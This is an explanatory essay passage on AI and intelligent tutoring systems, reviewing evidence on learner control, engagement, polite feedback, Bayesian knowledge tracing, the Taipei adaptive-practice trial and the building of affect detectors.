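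People interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) also asked for more control over storage, including memories that expire after a set time. But openness can change how people behave. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) cites earlier research in which people who knew a system was analysing them stopped responding spontaneously and adjusted how they wrote. A student who watches her skill bars might likewise choose easy problems to keep them full.

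### Simple models and human judgement

In 1990 John Self, one of the field's early theorists, published a paper on how to bypass what he called the intractable problem of student modelling. He thought designers were trying to infer too much when they could often ask the student, and that they had no reason to diagnose an error unless the diagnosis would change the teaching. He saw the program as a collaborator that could be wrong, so students would need to see its conclusions and help revise them.

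Misconception catalogues have a disappointing record, which supports Self's advice about diagnosis. Asking students has also become easier since 1990, when a program could do little with a typed explanation, because a language model can respond to one. Vanacore and colleagues propose that when the estimated chance of mastery is low, a chat tutor should ask the student to explain how she got her answer before it decides what to do. They also point out that conversation lets students make small choices that older tutors rarely offered, such as how to proceed with a problem or how to phrase an explanation.

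Ryan Baker, who develops methods for detecting students' behaviour from their data, made a related argument in his 2016 essay *Stupid Tutoring Systems, Intelligent Humans*. He observed that the tutoring systems in wide use were much simpler than the ones researchers wrote about. He argued that developers might therefore achieve more by giving people good information and letting them decide how to act on it. For example, a report might show a teacher that most of the class failed the same homework question. She can tell whether they need another lesson or the question was badly worded.

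The history of affect detectors fits this argument. Vanacore and colleagues, including Baker, write that the detectors became respectably accurate, but developers often logged the results for research and seldom used them to change the teaching. Baker and his coauthors still want affect detection in chat tutors, so the 2016 essay is better read as advice about where effort was producing results than as a case against automated teaching.

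A large randomised trial of Tutor CoPilot, described by Vanacore and colleagues, tested the division of labour that Baker favoured. While human tutors work with students, the software suggests what the tutors might say next, and the tutors decide what to send. Access to the suggestions raised students' probability of mastering a skill by an average of 4 percentage points. Students gained more if their tutors were less experienced or had been performing less well.

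The trial is good evidence that AI can help while a person keeps the final decision. It does not show that the person's decision helped, because it compared tutors who had AI suggestions with tutors who did not, and had no group taught by the AI alone. If the weakest tutors benefited most, the software was probably making up for gaps in their judgement, which could even count against the case for human judgement.

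Another trial came closer to showing what a human reviewer adds. Google DeepMind's LearnLM drafted messages for students on Eedi, a mathematics platform, and human tutors checked each message before it went out. More than three-quarters needed no major revision. Vanacore and colleagues take this as a sign that even specially trained models may still need human oversight. A school with few tutors might reasonably question whether checking every message is the best use of their time. That depends on how much harm the remaining messages would have done without revision, which the proportion does not measure.

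### Learners who overrate themselves and teachers who steer

Supporters of system-regulated help reply that learners will misread an open model or inflate it, just as they misjudge when they need a hint. Some evidence supports this. When 110 children aged ten to twelve used VisMod, a system that let them discuss its estimates of their knowledge of cell biology, they tended to raise their level more than lower it. Some of those increases may have been deserved, because the software could have underrated the children. In another study that Bull describes, researchers put errors into students' models to see whether the students would correct them, and found that letting students edit a model could make it more accurate.

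Designers can also let students challenge the tutor's estimate of their skill without giving them the final say. EER-Tutor responds to a challenge with a test question, so a student who has mastered the skill can prove it in a minute or two, and one who hasn't finds out. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) mentions anecdotal evidence that students trusted a tutor with an open model more when they could not change its assessment. One possible reason is that an estimate students can change themselves tells them little beyond what they already thought.

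None of these designs helps a student who overrates herself and declines the test. A defender of learner control would let her go ahead, arguing that she will learn more from a few evenings of struggling with problems that are too hard than from being corrected by the software. That is reasonable when she can easily recover from the mistake, but less so a week before an exam or if she is nine years old.

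Teachers usually make such decisions for nine-year-olds, and they steer pupils too. A teacher who sets homework overrides what some pupils would have chosen, for their own good and often without asking them. She has an advantage over the software partly because she may know things it has no record of, such as that a pupil has been ill, and partly because pupils can argue with her and parents can complain to the school. When VisMod's pupils went through their models with a teacher, they discussed each concept together and changed the estimates one at a time. This takes too long for a teacher with thirty pupils to do often.

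Leaving decisions with teachers is different from leaving them with learners. If a pupil wants a hint that her teacher has told the software to withhold, respecting the teacher's judgement means overriding the pupil's. EI-OSM resolves such conflicts in the teacher's favour, which most people would accept in a primary school. An adult learning statistics from a chat assistant at home has no teacher, so the choice is between the user's judgement and the developer's.

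## The case for a tutor that learners enjoy using

An adult learning statistics at home can also close the tutor. Supporters of the two views described so far disagree about who should decide what happens during a lesson, but they all assume that the lesson takes place. People who put enjoyment first see liking the tutor as a condition of benefiting from it, because even a tutor with an accurate learner model and well-timed hints can't teach someone who never opens it.

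Their argument is strongest against tutors that withhold help. Suppose students learn twice as much per hour from a strict tutor as from a friendly one, but use it for only a third as long. By the end of the year, they will have learned a third less. The first to give up will probably be the students who find the subject hardest, since confident students can put up with a dull or demanding program. An evaluation that tested only the students who kept going would wrongly favour the strict tutor. The ninth-graders in Kapur's experiment spent forty minutes failing to find a formula, but they were in a classroom and couldn't leave. Some of them would probably have stopped after ten minutes if they had been alone at home.

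### The five-percent problem

Makers of learning software often report gains for students who used a program "as recommended". In *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024), the education adviser Laurence Holt looked into how many students did so and found that companies usually reported the number in a footnote, if at all.

The figure of 5 per cent comes from *Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups*, a study by Khan Academy researchers Grimaldi, Weatherholtz and Hill. They analysed the records of 181,359 American students in grades 3 to 8 during the 2020–21 school year. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers online lessons and exercises, recommended at least 30 minutes of maths practice a week. Only 8,587 students, or 4.7 per cent, did that much. Another 9 per cent practised for 15 to 29 minutes, 45 per cent for less than 15, and 41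 per cent not at all.

Students who followed the recommendation improved by 0.26 standard deviations more than similar students who practised for under 15 minutes. Heavier users also improved more in reading, which maths practice should hardly affect, so Grimaldi and colleagues reached that figure by subtracting the reading difference. This corrects for general advantages such as supportive parents, but not for a particular enthusiasm for maths.

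The 4.7 per cent is not the share of children who like the software. The pandemic disrupted that school year, and some students may have had teachers who never assigned the program. Among students who used it at all, the share was 8 per cent. Teachers, schools and districts accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in use. Holt describes a similar finding about DreamBox, a competing program, whose use depended more on teachers and schools than on students' preferences. Holt also writes that other programs have similarly low shares, but gives no figures. If use depends mostly on whether a teacher sets aside a lesson for the software, making it more enjoyable may increase its use less than supporters of the third view expect.

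A program's design can still put students off. Stacy Marple, a researcher who has observed several of these programs in classrooms, told Holt about a seventh-grade student whose program instructed her to "isolate the variable". She didn't know what the question meant and had no way to look it up, so she clicked each answer in turn. In another class, few students watched the explanatory videos because the program counted a video as a hint and deducted points, presumably to stop students from relying on hints.

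### The Goblins study

Goblins is a maths practice website where an AI tutor helps students through problems by text, speech and drawings on a virtual whiteboard. Schools in Deer Valley, Arizona, introduced it to 6,000 middle schoolers in 2025–26, and Jing Liu of the University of Maryland released a study of the results in October 2026. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end maths test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. Half of the students used it that much.

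If both programs caused the differences their researchers measured, there would be a good case for the third view. A gain of 0.26 for 4.7 per cent of students averages about 0.012 across all students, while a gain of 0.11 for half of students averages 0.055. The program with the smaller effect would have done over four times as much good because more students used it.

But the study can't show that Goblins caused the difference. Students weren't randomly assigned to it, and those who solved more problems may have been keener on maths and done better anyway. Their teachers differed too. The district encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling students, but some assigned it to whole classes and others ignored it.

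The size of the difference is another reason for doubt. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, estimate from a randomised trial that an hour of practice on Khan Academy raises maths scores by about 0.007 standard deviations. The estimate is imprecise, but at that rate a gain of 0.11 would take about 15 hours, or nearly half an hour a week for most of a school year. Only 6 per cent of the Deer Valley students used Goblins for half an hour a week. Either students learn several times as much in an hour on Goblins as in an hour on Khan Academy, or much of the difference has another cause. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the Deer Valley study, hopes to fund a randomised trial.

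The company's claims about reach need similar care. Goblins advertises that 55 per cent of Deer Valley students reached a useful level of practice, "about twelve times the reach" of Khan Academy. But the two products were held to very different levels. Goblins' level was two problems, which take about three minutes if ten take roughly 15, as the company estimates. Khan Academy's was half an hour a week. At half an hour a week for both, the figures are 6 per cent for Goblins and 4.7 per cent for Khan Academy.

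That so many students kept doing a little is still encouraging. Liu thinks they wanted to use Goblins because they could talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher in English, Spanish and other languages. But teachers chose and assigned the problems, so some students may just have been doing what they were told.

### Learning more and feeling more engaged

A randomised trial at Harvard University found that students could learn more from an AI tutor than in class, and feel more engaged. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues ran the trial in autumn 2023 with 194 students on an introductory physics course, and published it in 2025. In the first week, one group learned a topic from the tutor in their rooms while the other had the lesson in class. The groups swapped for the second week's topic. The classes were already good, with students working on problems together and getting feedback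 from the instructor.

According to preliminary figures in Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), students averaged 4.4 on a test after the AI lessons and 3.6 after the classes. Their improvement over what they knew beforehand was about twice as large with the tutor. They also reported feeling more engaged and motivated. They spent less time on the AI lessons than in the classes, according to The Hechinger Report.

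Kestin's team instructed the tutor to keep its messages short, reveal only one step at a time and encourage students to try a problem before seeing the solution. A tutor can evidently hold back some help without losing students' interest, at least for two lessons.

The trial didn't test whether students would choose to use such a tutor, because the researchers scheduled the AI sessions and supervised them over Zoom. The students were all at Harvard, which limits how far the result generalizes. They also took the tests at the end of each session, so the scores don't measure what they remembered a month later.

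We also can't conclude that students learned more because they felt engaged. Miller pointed out that in class, well-prepared students are sometimes bored while others struggle to keep up. A tutor that lets each student set the pace could make both groups feel more engaged and teach them more, without either effect causing the other. The researchers also asked how much students enjoyed each kind of lesson, but the Harvard Gazette reports improvements in engagement and motivation, not enjoyment.

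### Polite tutors

Learners may also give up because of how a tutor corrects them, and accurate feedback can't help them once they stop. Beginners make many mistakes, and a program that responds to each one with "Incorrect. Try again" may convince some of them that they have no talent for the subject.

*The Politeness Effect in an Intelligent Foreign Language Tutoring System* (Wang and Johnson, 2008) cites earlier observations that expert human tutors often criticise indirectly to avoid damaging a learner's motivation. It explains this with politeness theory, which holds that people in all cultures want others to approve of them and want to act without interference. Telling a learner that she is wrong threatens her desire for approval, and telling her what to do next threatens her desire to act freely.

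Wang and Johnson tested polite feedback in Tactical Iraqi, a program that taught spoken Iraqi Arabic to American military personnel. They randomly assigned adult volunteers to one of two versions and had them study for two hours. A learner using the direct version might see "No, that means 'This is a sergeant.' Try again." The polite version first mentioned that the question was usually hard, then gave the same correction and suggested trying it again together.

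Among the 50 people in the analysis, overall quiz scores were similar, at 7.08 for the polite version and 6.56 for the direct one. The polite group did better on the hardest questions, which required a spoken answer, and became more confident that they could learn the language. They did slightly worse on multiple-choice questions, though that difference may be due to chance. The advantage on spoken questions is weak evidence because it was the only significant one among three types of question.

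Other results are mixed. In earlier experiments, Wang, Johnson and Mayer found that people learned more from polite feedback, particularly if they preferred indirect criticism. Wang and Johnson found no such effect of preference in their 2008 experiment, and McLaren found no benefit from politeness in real classrooms. Wang and Johnson paid their volunteers $40 to take part, so their experiment was a poor test of whether blunt correction makes people quit. It is still reasonable to worry that it does, especially for learners who already doubt themselves.

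Polite feedback need not be sycophantic, since the learners who got it still found out that they were wrong. But the software chose its polite phrases at random from a set of templates, so a learner might have read that a question was usually hard when most people got it right. A more truthful tutor would reassure learners this way only when its records supported it.

A kind manner may not be enough to win students over, either. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher in Indiana, liked the encouraging tone of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, according to WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. Her students didn't much care for it and were frustrated that Khanmigo sometimes made mistakes and wouldn't give them the answer.

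### Time, enjoyment and effort

People use "engagement" to mean the time a student spends with a tutor, how much she enjoys it, or how hard she works on the problems it sets. The five-percent problem is about time. Productive struggle requires effort, and a student can enjoy an hour with a tutor without making any. The Harvard Gazette headlined its article "Engagement doubled", but the result that doubled was learning.

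Oreopoulos and Low's trial shows that students can spend time with a tutor without putting in much effort. In 18 Tennessee middle schools, they randomly chose which grades would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during remedial maths sessions that students already had to attend. This largely solved the problem of getting students to spend time practising, and they averaged about 30 minutes a week. Nearly all of those whose messages the researchers analysed tried Khanmigo at least once, but only 14.5 per cent of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. About 39 per cent were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions and 24 per cent were clicks on suggested prompts. Most of the rest were replies such as "idk", requests for the answer, or off-task messages, including requests for raps and jokes.

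Khanmigo's questions invite bare answers, so students who give them aren't necessarily lazy, as Oreopoulos and Low acknowledge. Students may also have been thinking hard without typing anything. Still, the program raised scores by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what the researchers would expect from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo harder to overlook by opening the chat window automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to it.

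Students who spend more time on a program don't necessarily learn more from it. Oreopoulos and Low describe a study in which human tutors encouraged children to use a reading platform. The children used it more, but their reading scores did not improve. Enjoyment can even compete with effort, since a student who asks her maths tutor for a joke may be having a better time than one working out the area of a triangle.

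The third view is therefore most convincing as the claim that a learner has to like a tutor at least enough to come back and keep trying. Making the tutor more enjoyable than that may be worthwhile for its own sake, but it won't necessarily teach her more, and a high rating doesn't show whether she was working or just having fun.

Counting how much students get through can also mislead developers. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which more than 6,000 middle schoolers practised maths with or without an AI tutor. Those with the tutor progressed more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered more of them correctly. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* reports that students learned slightly more when they had the tutor and also had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. A developer who judged the software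 by the number of questions attempted would have concluded that adding the tutor made it worse.

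## Can a system tell what a learner knows?

A tutor that decides when to help needs a better estimate of what a student knows than she has herself. It can't observe her knowledge, so it has to infer it from what she does, and the same action often has several explanations. She may get a step right because she knows the rule, because she guessed, or because somebody told her the answer, and she may get it wrong because she never learned the rule or because she mistyped a digit.

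The standard way to weigh these explanations is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed for a Carnegie Mellon programming tutor in the early 1990s. It is simple enough to work through by hand, so its mistakes are easy to see.

### Four numbers and two updates

The method treats each skill separately and assumes that a student has either learned it or not. Four probabilities describe each skill:

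- initial knowledge (L₀), the chance that she knows the skill before the first problem that uses it
- learning (T), the chance that she picks it up from any one problem, if she doesn't know it yet
- slip (S), the chance that she gets a step wrong although she knows the skill
- guess (G), the chance that she gets a step right although she doesn't

The tutor keeps a running estimate L, which starts at L₀, and updates it twice after every answer. The first update uses the answer as evidence about whether she already knew the skill:

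after a right answer, K = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

after a wrong answer, K = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

In both cases the top line is the chance that she knew the skill and gave that answer, and the bottom line is the chance of that answer whether she knew the skill or not. The second update allows for her having learned something from the problem:

new L = K + (1 − K)T

Suppose a learner's initial knowledge is 0.4, learning 0.1, slip 0.1 and guess 0.2. Before the first problem, the chance that she knows the skill and answers correctly is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. The chance that she doesn't know it and guesses correctly is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12. If she gets it right, the probability that she knew the skill is 0.36 / 0.48, or 0.75. Adding a tenth of the remaining 0.25, for the chance that she has just learned the skill, raises the estimate to about 0.78. Another right answer raises it to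 0.95 and a third to 0.99.

Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, counted a skill as mastered once its estimate reached 0.95, which became the usual threshold. The second estimate in the example is 0.945 before rounding, so this student would do a third problem and then move on. If she had got the first problem wrong, her estimate would have dropped to 0.17. A mistake after three right answers would lower the estimate only to 0.92, because a slip would be the more likely explanation.

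### When somebody else supplies the answer

If the student's brother sits beside her and tells her many of the answers, she might get a step right 60 per cent of the time without knowing the skill, instead of 20 per cent. A tutor that accounted for this would set the guess rate at 0.6, and its estimates of her knowledge would rise much more slowly.

| Right answers in a row | Estimate if guess is 0.2 | Estimate if guess is 0.6 |
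|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

A tutor that doesn't account for the brother declares mastery after three right answers in a row, when it estimates a 0.99 probability that she has the skill. The correct probability is 0.79, which leaves about a one in five chance that she still lacks it. It would take seven right answers in a row to justify an estimate above 0.95.

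When a student gets help from the tutor's own hints, the software records it and can give the answer less credit. It can also use these records to look for gaming the system, where a student extracts answers from hints instead of working them out. It has no record of help from a brother, a classmate or a chat assistant open in another window.

Raising the guess rate for everyone would be a poor remedy, because a student who works alone would then need seven correct answers instead of three to show the same knowledge. Developers may not allow such a high rate anyway. Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, recounts that Baker, Corbett and Aleven capped both guess and slip at 0.5 because they held that higher values make no sense. The cap is reasonable for a student working alone, but it rules out the true guess rate for one who is getting a lot of help.

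### Where the four numbers come from

Developers estimate the four probabilities from the records of earlier students, and those records can be ambiguous. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, pointed out that quite different sets of numbers can predict the same performance. Van de Sande later showed why. If you average over many students, the predicted share of right answers follows a curve that depends on initial knowledge and guessing only through one combined quantity:

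A = (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀)

In the example, A is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. But A is also 0.42 if nobody knew the skill at the start and the guess rate was 0.48. With slip and learning unchanged, both versions predict that 48 per cent of the class will get the first problem right, and their predictions for the class also match on every later problem. Their estimates for individual students differ sharply. After a student gets three answers right, the probability that she knows the skill is 0.99 in the first version and 0.45 in the second.

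The ambiguity comes from averaging. Van de Sande explains that all four numbers make a difference if a developer fits the model to each student's own sequence of right and wrong answers. In *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) agree that the data can determine the numbers under mild conditions, but they find that the best-fitting numbers sometimes contradict their intended meanings. If guess and slip add up to more than 1, for instance, a right answer lowers the estimate of the student's knowledge and a wrong one raises it. Doroudi and Brunskill show that this can happen when students learn in a way the model doesn't allow for.

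Even when a unique answer exists in principle, the usual fitting algorithm can return several sets of numbers that all look viable, as Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro note in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles* (2024). A developer who picks one of them is also choosing, perhaps without realising it, how soon students will move on.

Learning probably differs from the model. Knowledge tracing has no forgetting, so a skill mastered in October still counts as mastered in May unless the student gets more problems on it. It also treats a skill as either known or unknown. In the psychological theory behind the Carnegie Mellon tutors, as Corbett and colleagues describe it, skills strengthen with practice and gradually become faster and more reliable.

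### Checking the estimates against a quiz

Corbett and Anderson tested their estimates on 25 students learning the programming language Lisp. Everyone did 40 required exercises, and the tutor then assigned extra ones until its estimate for each of 35 rules reached 0.95. Students needed 23 extra exercises on average, but one student needed only 1 and another needed 49.

The estimates predicted students' accuracy inside the tutor fairly well. Across 203 steps, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.71. An earlier experiment found that students did better on a test when the tutor used its estimates to assign extra exercises.

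They did not mean the same thing for every student, though. If all 25 had mastered the rules, those who needed more practice should have caught up by the quiz, but the more exercises a student had needed, the worse she tended to do, with a correlation of −0.44. Corbett and Anderson suggest some explanations that are compatible with mastery, such as differences in how students prepared for the quiz or coped with a different programming environment.

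They also suggest two faults in the model. It used the same four numbers for every student, although those who did well on the quiz seem to have started with more knowledge and learned slightly faster. The tutor would then have given quick students more practice than they needed and slow students too little. The model may also have credited students with the right rule when they had learned a wrong one. A student with an everyday idea of a list can take the first item from a simple one without understanding how Lisp puts lists inside other lists. Her answers would look like mastery until the lists became more complicated.

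### Practice without mastery

A tutor that waits for 0.95 will keep setting problems for as long as a student stays below it. In 2013, Beck and Gong called the result "wheel-spinning", after a car stuck in snow. They counted a student as wheel-spinning if she hadn't mastered a skill after ten chances to practise it. This happened in about 31 per cent of the student-skill pairs they examined in a Carnegie Mellon algebra tutor, and 38 per cent of those in ASSISTments, a maths homework platform.

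Knowledge tracing contributes to this because its learning rate never changes. In the worked example, a student who doesn't know the skill has a 10 per cent chance of learning it from the next problem, even if she has failed thirty in a row. The model's estimate of the probability that she knows the skill therefore never falls below about 11 per cent. The model cannot represent a student who can't learn this skill from this tutor, perhaps because she never understood fractions or can't follow the wording of the hints.

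Ten attempts is a rough cut-off. At a learning rate of 0.1, about 35 per cent of students who began without the skill would still lack it after ten problems by chance alone, and many of them would learn it with a few more. Researchers have since trained detectors on ASSISTments data to distinguish wheel-spinning from persistence that eventually succeeds, using nine or fewer of a student's attempts. The distinction matters because a student who is close to learning the skill needs another problem, while one who is stuck needs a different explanation, an easier topic or a teacher.

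Her tutor may well have estimated her knowledge correctly. An estimate of 0.11 is right if she doesn't know the skill, but it doesn't show why she doesn't know it. The tutor responds by assigning more practice, on the assumption that practice is what she lacks.

### Neural networks and language models

In 2015 Piech and colleagues introduced deep knowledge tracing, which, as *DeepTutor* (2026) recounts, replaced hand-built features with a recurrent neural network. The network processes a student's answers in order, and after each one it updates a long list of numbers that it uses to predict how likely she is to get any given question right. It can pick up patterns that the older method leaves out, such as one skill making another easier. But nobody decides beforehand what the numbers stand for, so a teacher can't look up the student's estimate for adding fractions and check what it is based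 on.

More complex models improve accuracy less than their complexity might suggest. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* extends Bayesian knowledge tracing and compares the results with the best models available. The measure is how often a model scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would get 0.5. On seven of eight real datasets, the extended models came within 0.04 of the best. One version also identified which problems exercise the same skill without being told, and performed as well as a model that used experts' lists. A school that wants to show students the estimates of what they know might reasonably accept a score 0.04 lower to get a model it can explain.

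*Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several general-purpose language models could predict students' answers to future questions. Small models trained only on students' past answers were more accurate, and they were also faster and cheaper by orders of magnitude. Most of the researchers work for Eedi, the maths platform, which has practical reasons to care about cost. Language models have improved a great deal since March 2026 and may have closed some of the accuracy gap. The cost gap will probably last longer, since one update in Bayesian knowledge tracing takes only a few multiplications.

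Others combine the two approaches. *Next Token Knowledge Tracing (2025)* builds knowledge tracing on what a pretrained language model has learned. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling (2025)* argues that language models on their own fall short of what responsible tutoring in schools requires. Yet Vanacore and colleagues observed that many chat tutors have little besides a language model.

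All these comparisons score a model on how well it predicts the next answer, which isn't quite the same as measuring what the student knows. If a student's brother always helps her, the most accurate prediction is that she will get the next problem right. A model could predict every answer correctly and still give no indication of how she would do in an exam without him. Corbett and Anderson's quiz was a harder test of a model for that reason, and few studies of newer models include a quiz like it.

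### A tutor that reads code edits and chats

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python tutor that uses a language model to gather evidence and a separate algorithm to estimate what the student knows. The researchers couldn't use ordinary knowledge tracing because students kept submitting code until it worked. Every student eventually solved every problem, but almost nobody did so on the first try, often because of a trivial error such as a missing bracket.

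Their algorithm estimates effort instead, meaning the number of serious attempts a student would need to solve a standard problem. Three numbers describe each student in each module of the course: how much effort she needs at first, how little she will need once she has learned all she can, and how fast she gets from one to the other. If E is her current effort, c the lowest she can reach, τ her learning speed and d the difficulty of the next problem (from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard), the model assumes that solving it changes her effort to:

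new E = c + (E − c) × exp(−τ(1.2 + d))

Suppose a student needs six attempts now, could get down to two, and has a learning speed of 0.2. She would need about 5.1 attempts after an easy problem and about 3.7 after a very hard one. Knowledge in this model is a matter of degree, so the tutor can represent a student who is improving slowly. The researchers assumed that harder problems teach more and built that assumption into the formula by hand.

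The language model mainly counts a student's attempts, ignoring submissions that only fix a typo or change the spacing. The filtered count explained 14 per cent of the variation in students' results, compared with 8 per cent for the raw count. The language model also scores students' conversations with the chatbot from 1 to 10. A student who asks what a line of code does scores higher than one who keeps asking for the answer. These scores help another model predict, at the start of each module, whether a student will be a fast or slow learner.

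The algorithm updates its estimate with a particle filter, which is a set of imaginary students ("particles"). Each particle has its own three numbers, taken from the records of real students, and a weight for how well it fits the current student. If there are only two particles, with equal weight, one might take four attempts on average at this problem and the other eight. If the current student takes four, the weight of the first particle rises from 50 to about 77 per cent. The reasoning is the same as in Bayesian knowledge tracing, but with many possible learners instead of two possible states.

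A planner then chooses among four levels of difficulty. For each level, it runs 50 simulations of the next ten problems and scores them by how closely the difficulty follows a pace the researchers set. The student gets a problem at the best-scoring level, and the planner starts again once she solves it.

### The Taipei trial

Chung and colleagues tested the system in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei, which ended in June 2025. They randomly assigned 1,047 students to the adaptive order of problems or to a fixed order that went from easy to hard in each module. Both groups had the same lectures and the same GPT-4o chatbot, which was instructed not to give away answers. Students in both groups had to solve at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems per module. They took the final exam on paper, without devices, and outside graders marked it.

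Among the 770 students in the main analysis, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the fixed group. On the 100-point exam, the fixed group averaged about 32 points and the adaptive group 3 to 4 points more. The researchers equate this to as much as six to nine months of schooling, though Angel Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The margin of error is wide, with the data consistent with an effect anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.28 standard deviations.

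The result depends partly on whom the researchers left out. As planned before the trial, they excluded 94 students who never took the exam and 29 from a single classroom flagged for cheating. They also excluded 154 final-year students, whose course ran early, so that the adaptive algorithm was working for only about half of it. This exclusion wasn't in the original plan, though it makes sense to leave out students who didn't get the full treatment. With the final-year students included, the effect falls to about 0.12 and is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. However, the exclusions removed almost equal numbers from the two groups, 137 students from one and 140 from the other.

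Beginners seem to have gained the most. Their scores rose by 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. This is plausible, since a fixed order may suit people who know the basics. Students at less selective schools also gained more than those at highly selective ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. The beginners had also volunteered for an optional course that could help them get into university, so the trial can't show how the system would work for students who didn't want to be there.

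### What caused the gain

Students in the adaptive group completed the same number of problems but spent about three minutes longer on each. Chung and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect comes through an intermediate step, here time or attempts. Nearly all of the gain came through these, and they concluded that adaptive problems had kept students more engaged.

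They randomly assigned the order of problems but not the time students spent. Something unmeasured, such as determination, could have led some students both to work longer and to do better in the exam. They calculated that the estimated role of time would disappear if such influences produced a correlation of about 0.3 between time spent and exam performance, which doesn't seem far-fetched.

Time and attempts are also ambiguous measures of engagement. The adaptive group got harder problems on average, and hard problems take longer, so its students might have spent more time even if they were no more engaged. Chung and colleagues tried to rule out difficulty as the cause using data from a pilot study that set difficulty at random. They found no significant overall effect on exam scores, but they had data on only 28 students. They estimated that an extra level of difficulty raised scores by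 0.42 standard deviations, though the effect could have been zero or twice as large.

The researchers' simulations make this explanation harder to dismiss. On a scale from 0 to 3, the adaptive algorithm chose problems with an average difficulty of 2.76 for fast learners and 2.68 for slow ones, so it gave everybody hard problems and adapted only slightly to each learner. The fixed order averaged 0.8, since nine of its fifteen problems were easy. The difference in difficulty between the adaptive and fixed problems was probably smaller in the real course, where the researchers describe the adaptive problems' difficulty as "somewhat higher". Still, a third group with a fixed but harder set of problems would have shown whether students benefited from the tutor's estimates of what they knew or just from harder problems.

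The trial also didn't test the signals from chats and code edits separately, because no group got an adaptive order that didn't use them. The evidence for those signals is that adding them improved the model's predictions. Its score for ranking fast learners above slow ones rose from 0.64 to 0.72, on the same scale where guessing gets 0.5, but the number of learners it classified correctly rose only from 71 to 73 out of 102.

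The trial is still stronger evidence than most of what came before. Chung and colleagues list two earlier experiments in which using Bayesian knowledge tracing to order maths problems showed no significant advantage over a simpler order. Each had about 70 students, far too few to detect an effect of 0.15. The Taipei trial gives good reason to think that a tutor can choose practice problems better than one common fixed order does, at least for motivated beginners.

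### When an estimate is good enough to act on

How accurate a tutor's estimate of a student needs to be depends on the decision. Overestimating her knowledge usually does more harm than underestimating it, because she moves on without a skill that the next topic may need, rather than just doing a few problems too many. Overestimates are also harder to notice, because the tutor stops asking about a skill once it counts as mastered.

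The 0.95 threshold implies a view of how much worse it is to overestimate what a student knows than to underestimate it. Suppose an unnecessary problem takes a student two minutes. At an estimate of 0.95, another problem has a 95 per cent chance of wasting those two minutes and a 5 per cent chance of catching a student who isn't ready. Ignoring anything she might learn from the extra problem, the two risks balance if moving on too early would lose her 38 minutes, or 19 times as much. The loss may be greater than that if the rest of the course builds on the skill. If she will practise it again next week, the loss is probably smaller, and the tutor could let her move on sooner.

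A tutor's mistakes matter less when they correct themselves. If the Taipei tutor wrongly took a student for a fast learner, she would struggle with a problem or two, and the tutor would reweight its particles and give her an easier one. A prediction that is right 72 per cent of the time is good enough for choosing her next problem, but it would be a bad basis for putting her in a slower class, where she might not get the problems that could show it was wrong. Refusing her a hint falls between these cases, because she can recover from losing a few minutes but may stop using the tutor if she loses a whole evening.

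When a tutor can't tell whether a student has had help, it can set her a question in class or somewhere else where she has to work alone. In the example with the brother, the correct estimate after three answers was 0.79. Answering one more question without him would take her two minutes. A right answer would raise the estimate to about 0.95, and a wrong one would lower it to 0.38.

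## Can a system tell what a learner feels and wants?

Researchers can check a tutor's estimate of what a student knows by giving her a quiz without help, but they have no comparable test for boredom. If the tutor classifies her as bored, they can compare that result only with her own report or observers' judgments, and both can be wrong. Her wishes are even harder to check, because she may not have decided what she wants or may want two things at once.

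Designers of tutoring systems have focused on feelings, mainly boredom, confusion and frustration. Language models also respond to signs of what a person wants from a reply, such as comfort or criticism.

### How researchers build an affect detector

Building a detector usually starts with people watching students. In two of the three studies in *Better to Be Frustrated than Bored* (Baker, D'Mello and colleagues, 2010), pairs of trained observers stood diagonally behind or in front of high-school students in the Philippines. They watched each student for twenty seconds at a time out of the corners of their eyes, so that students couldn't easily tell who was being observed. Their guide listed typical signs of each state. A bored student might slouch or say "This is boring!", a confused one might keep looking at the same part of the screen, and a frustrated one might bang on the keyboard.

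Both observers labelled the same moments, so the researchers could measure how often they agreed beyond what chance would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

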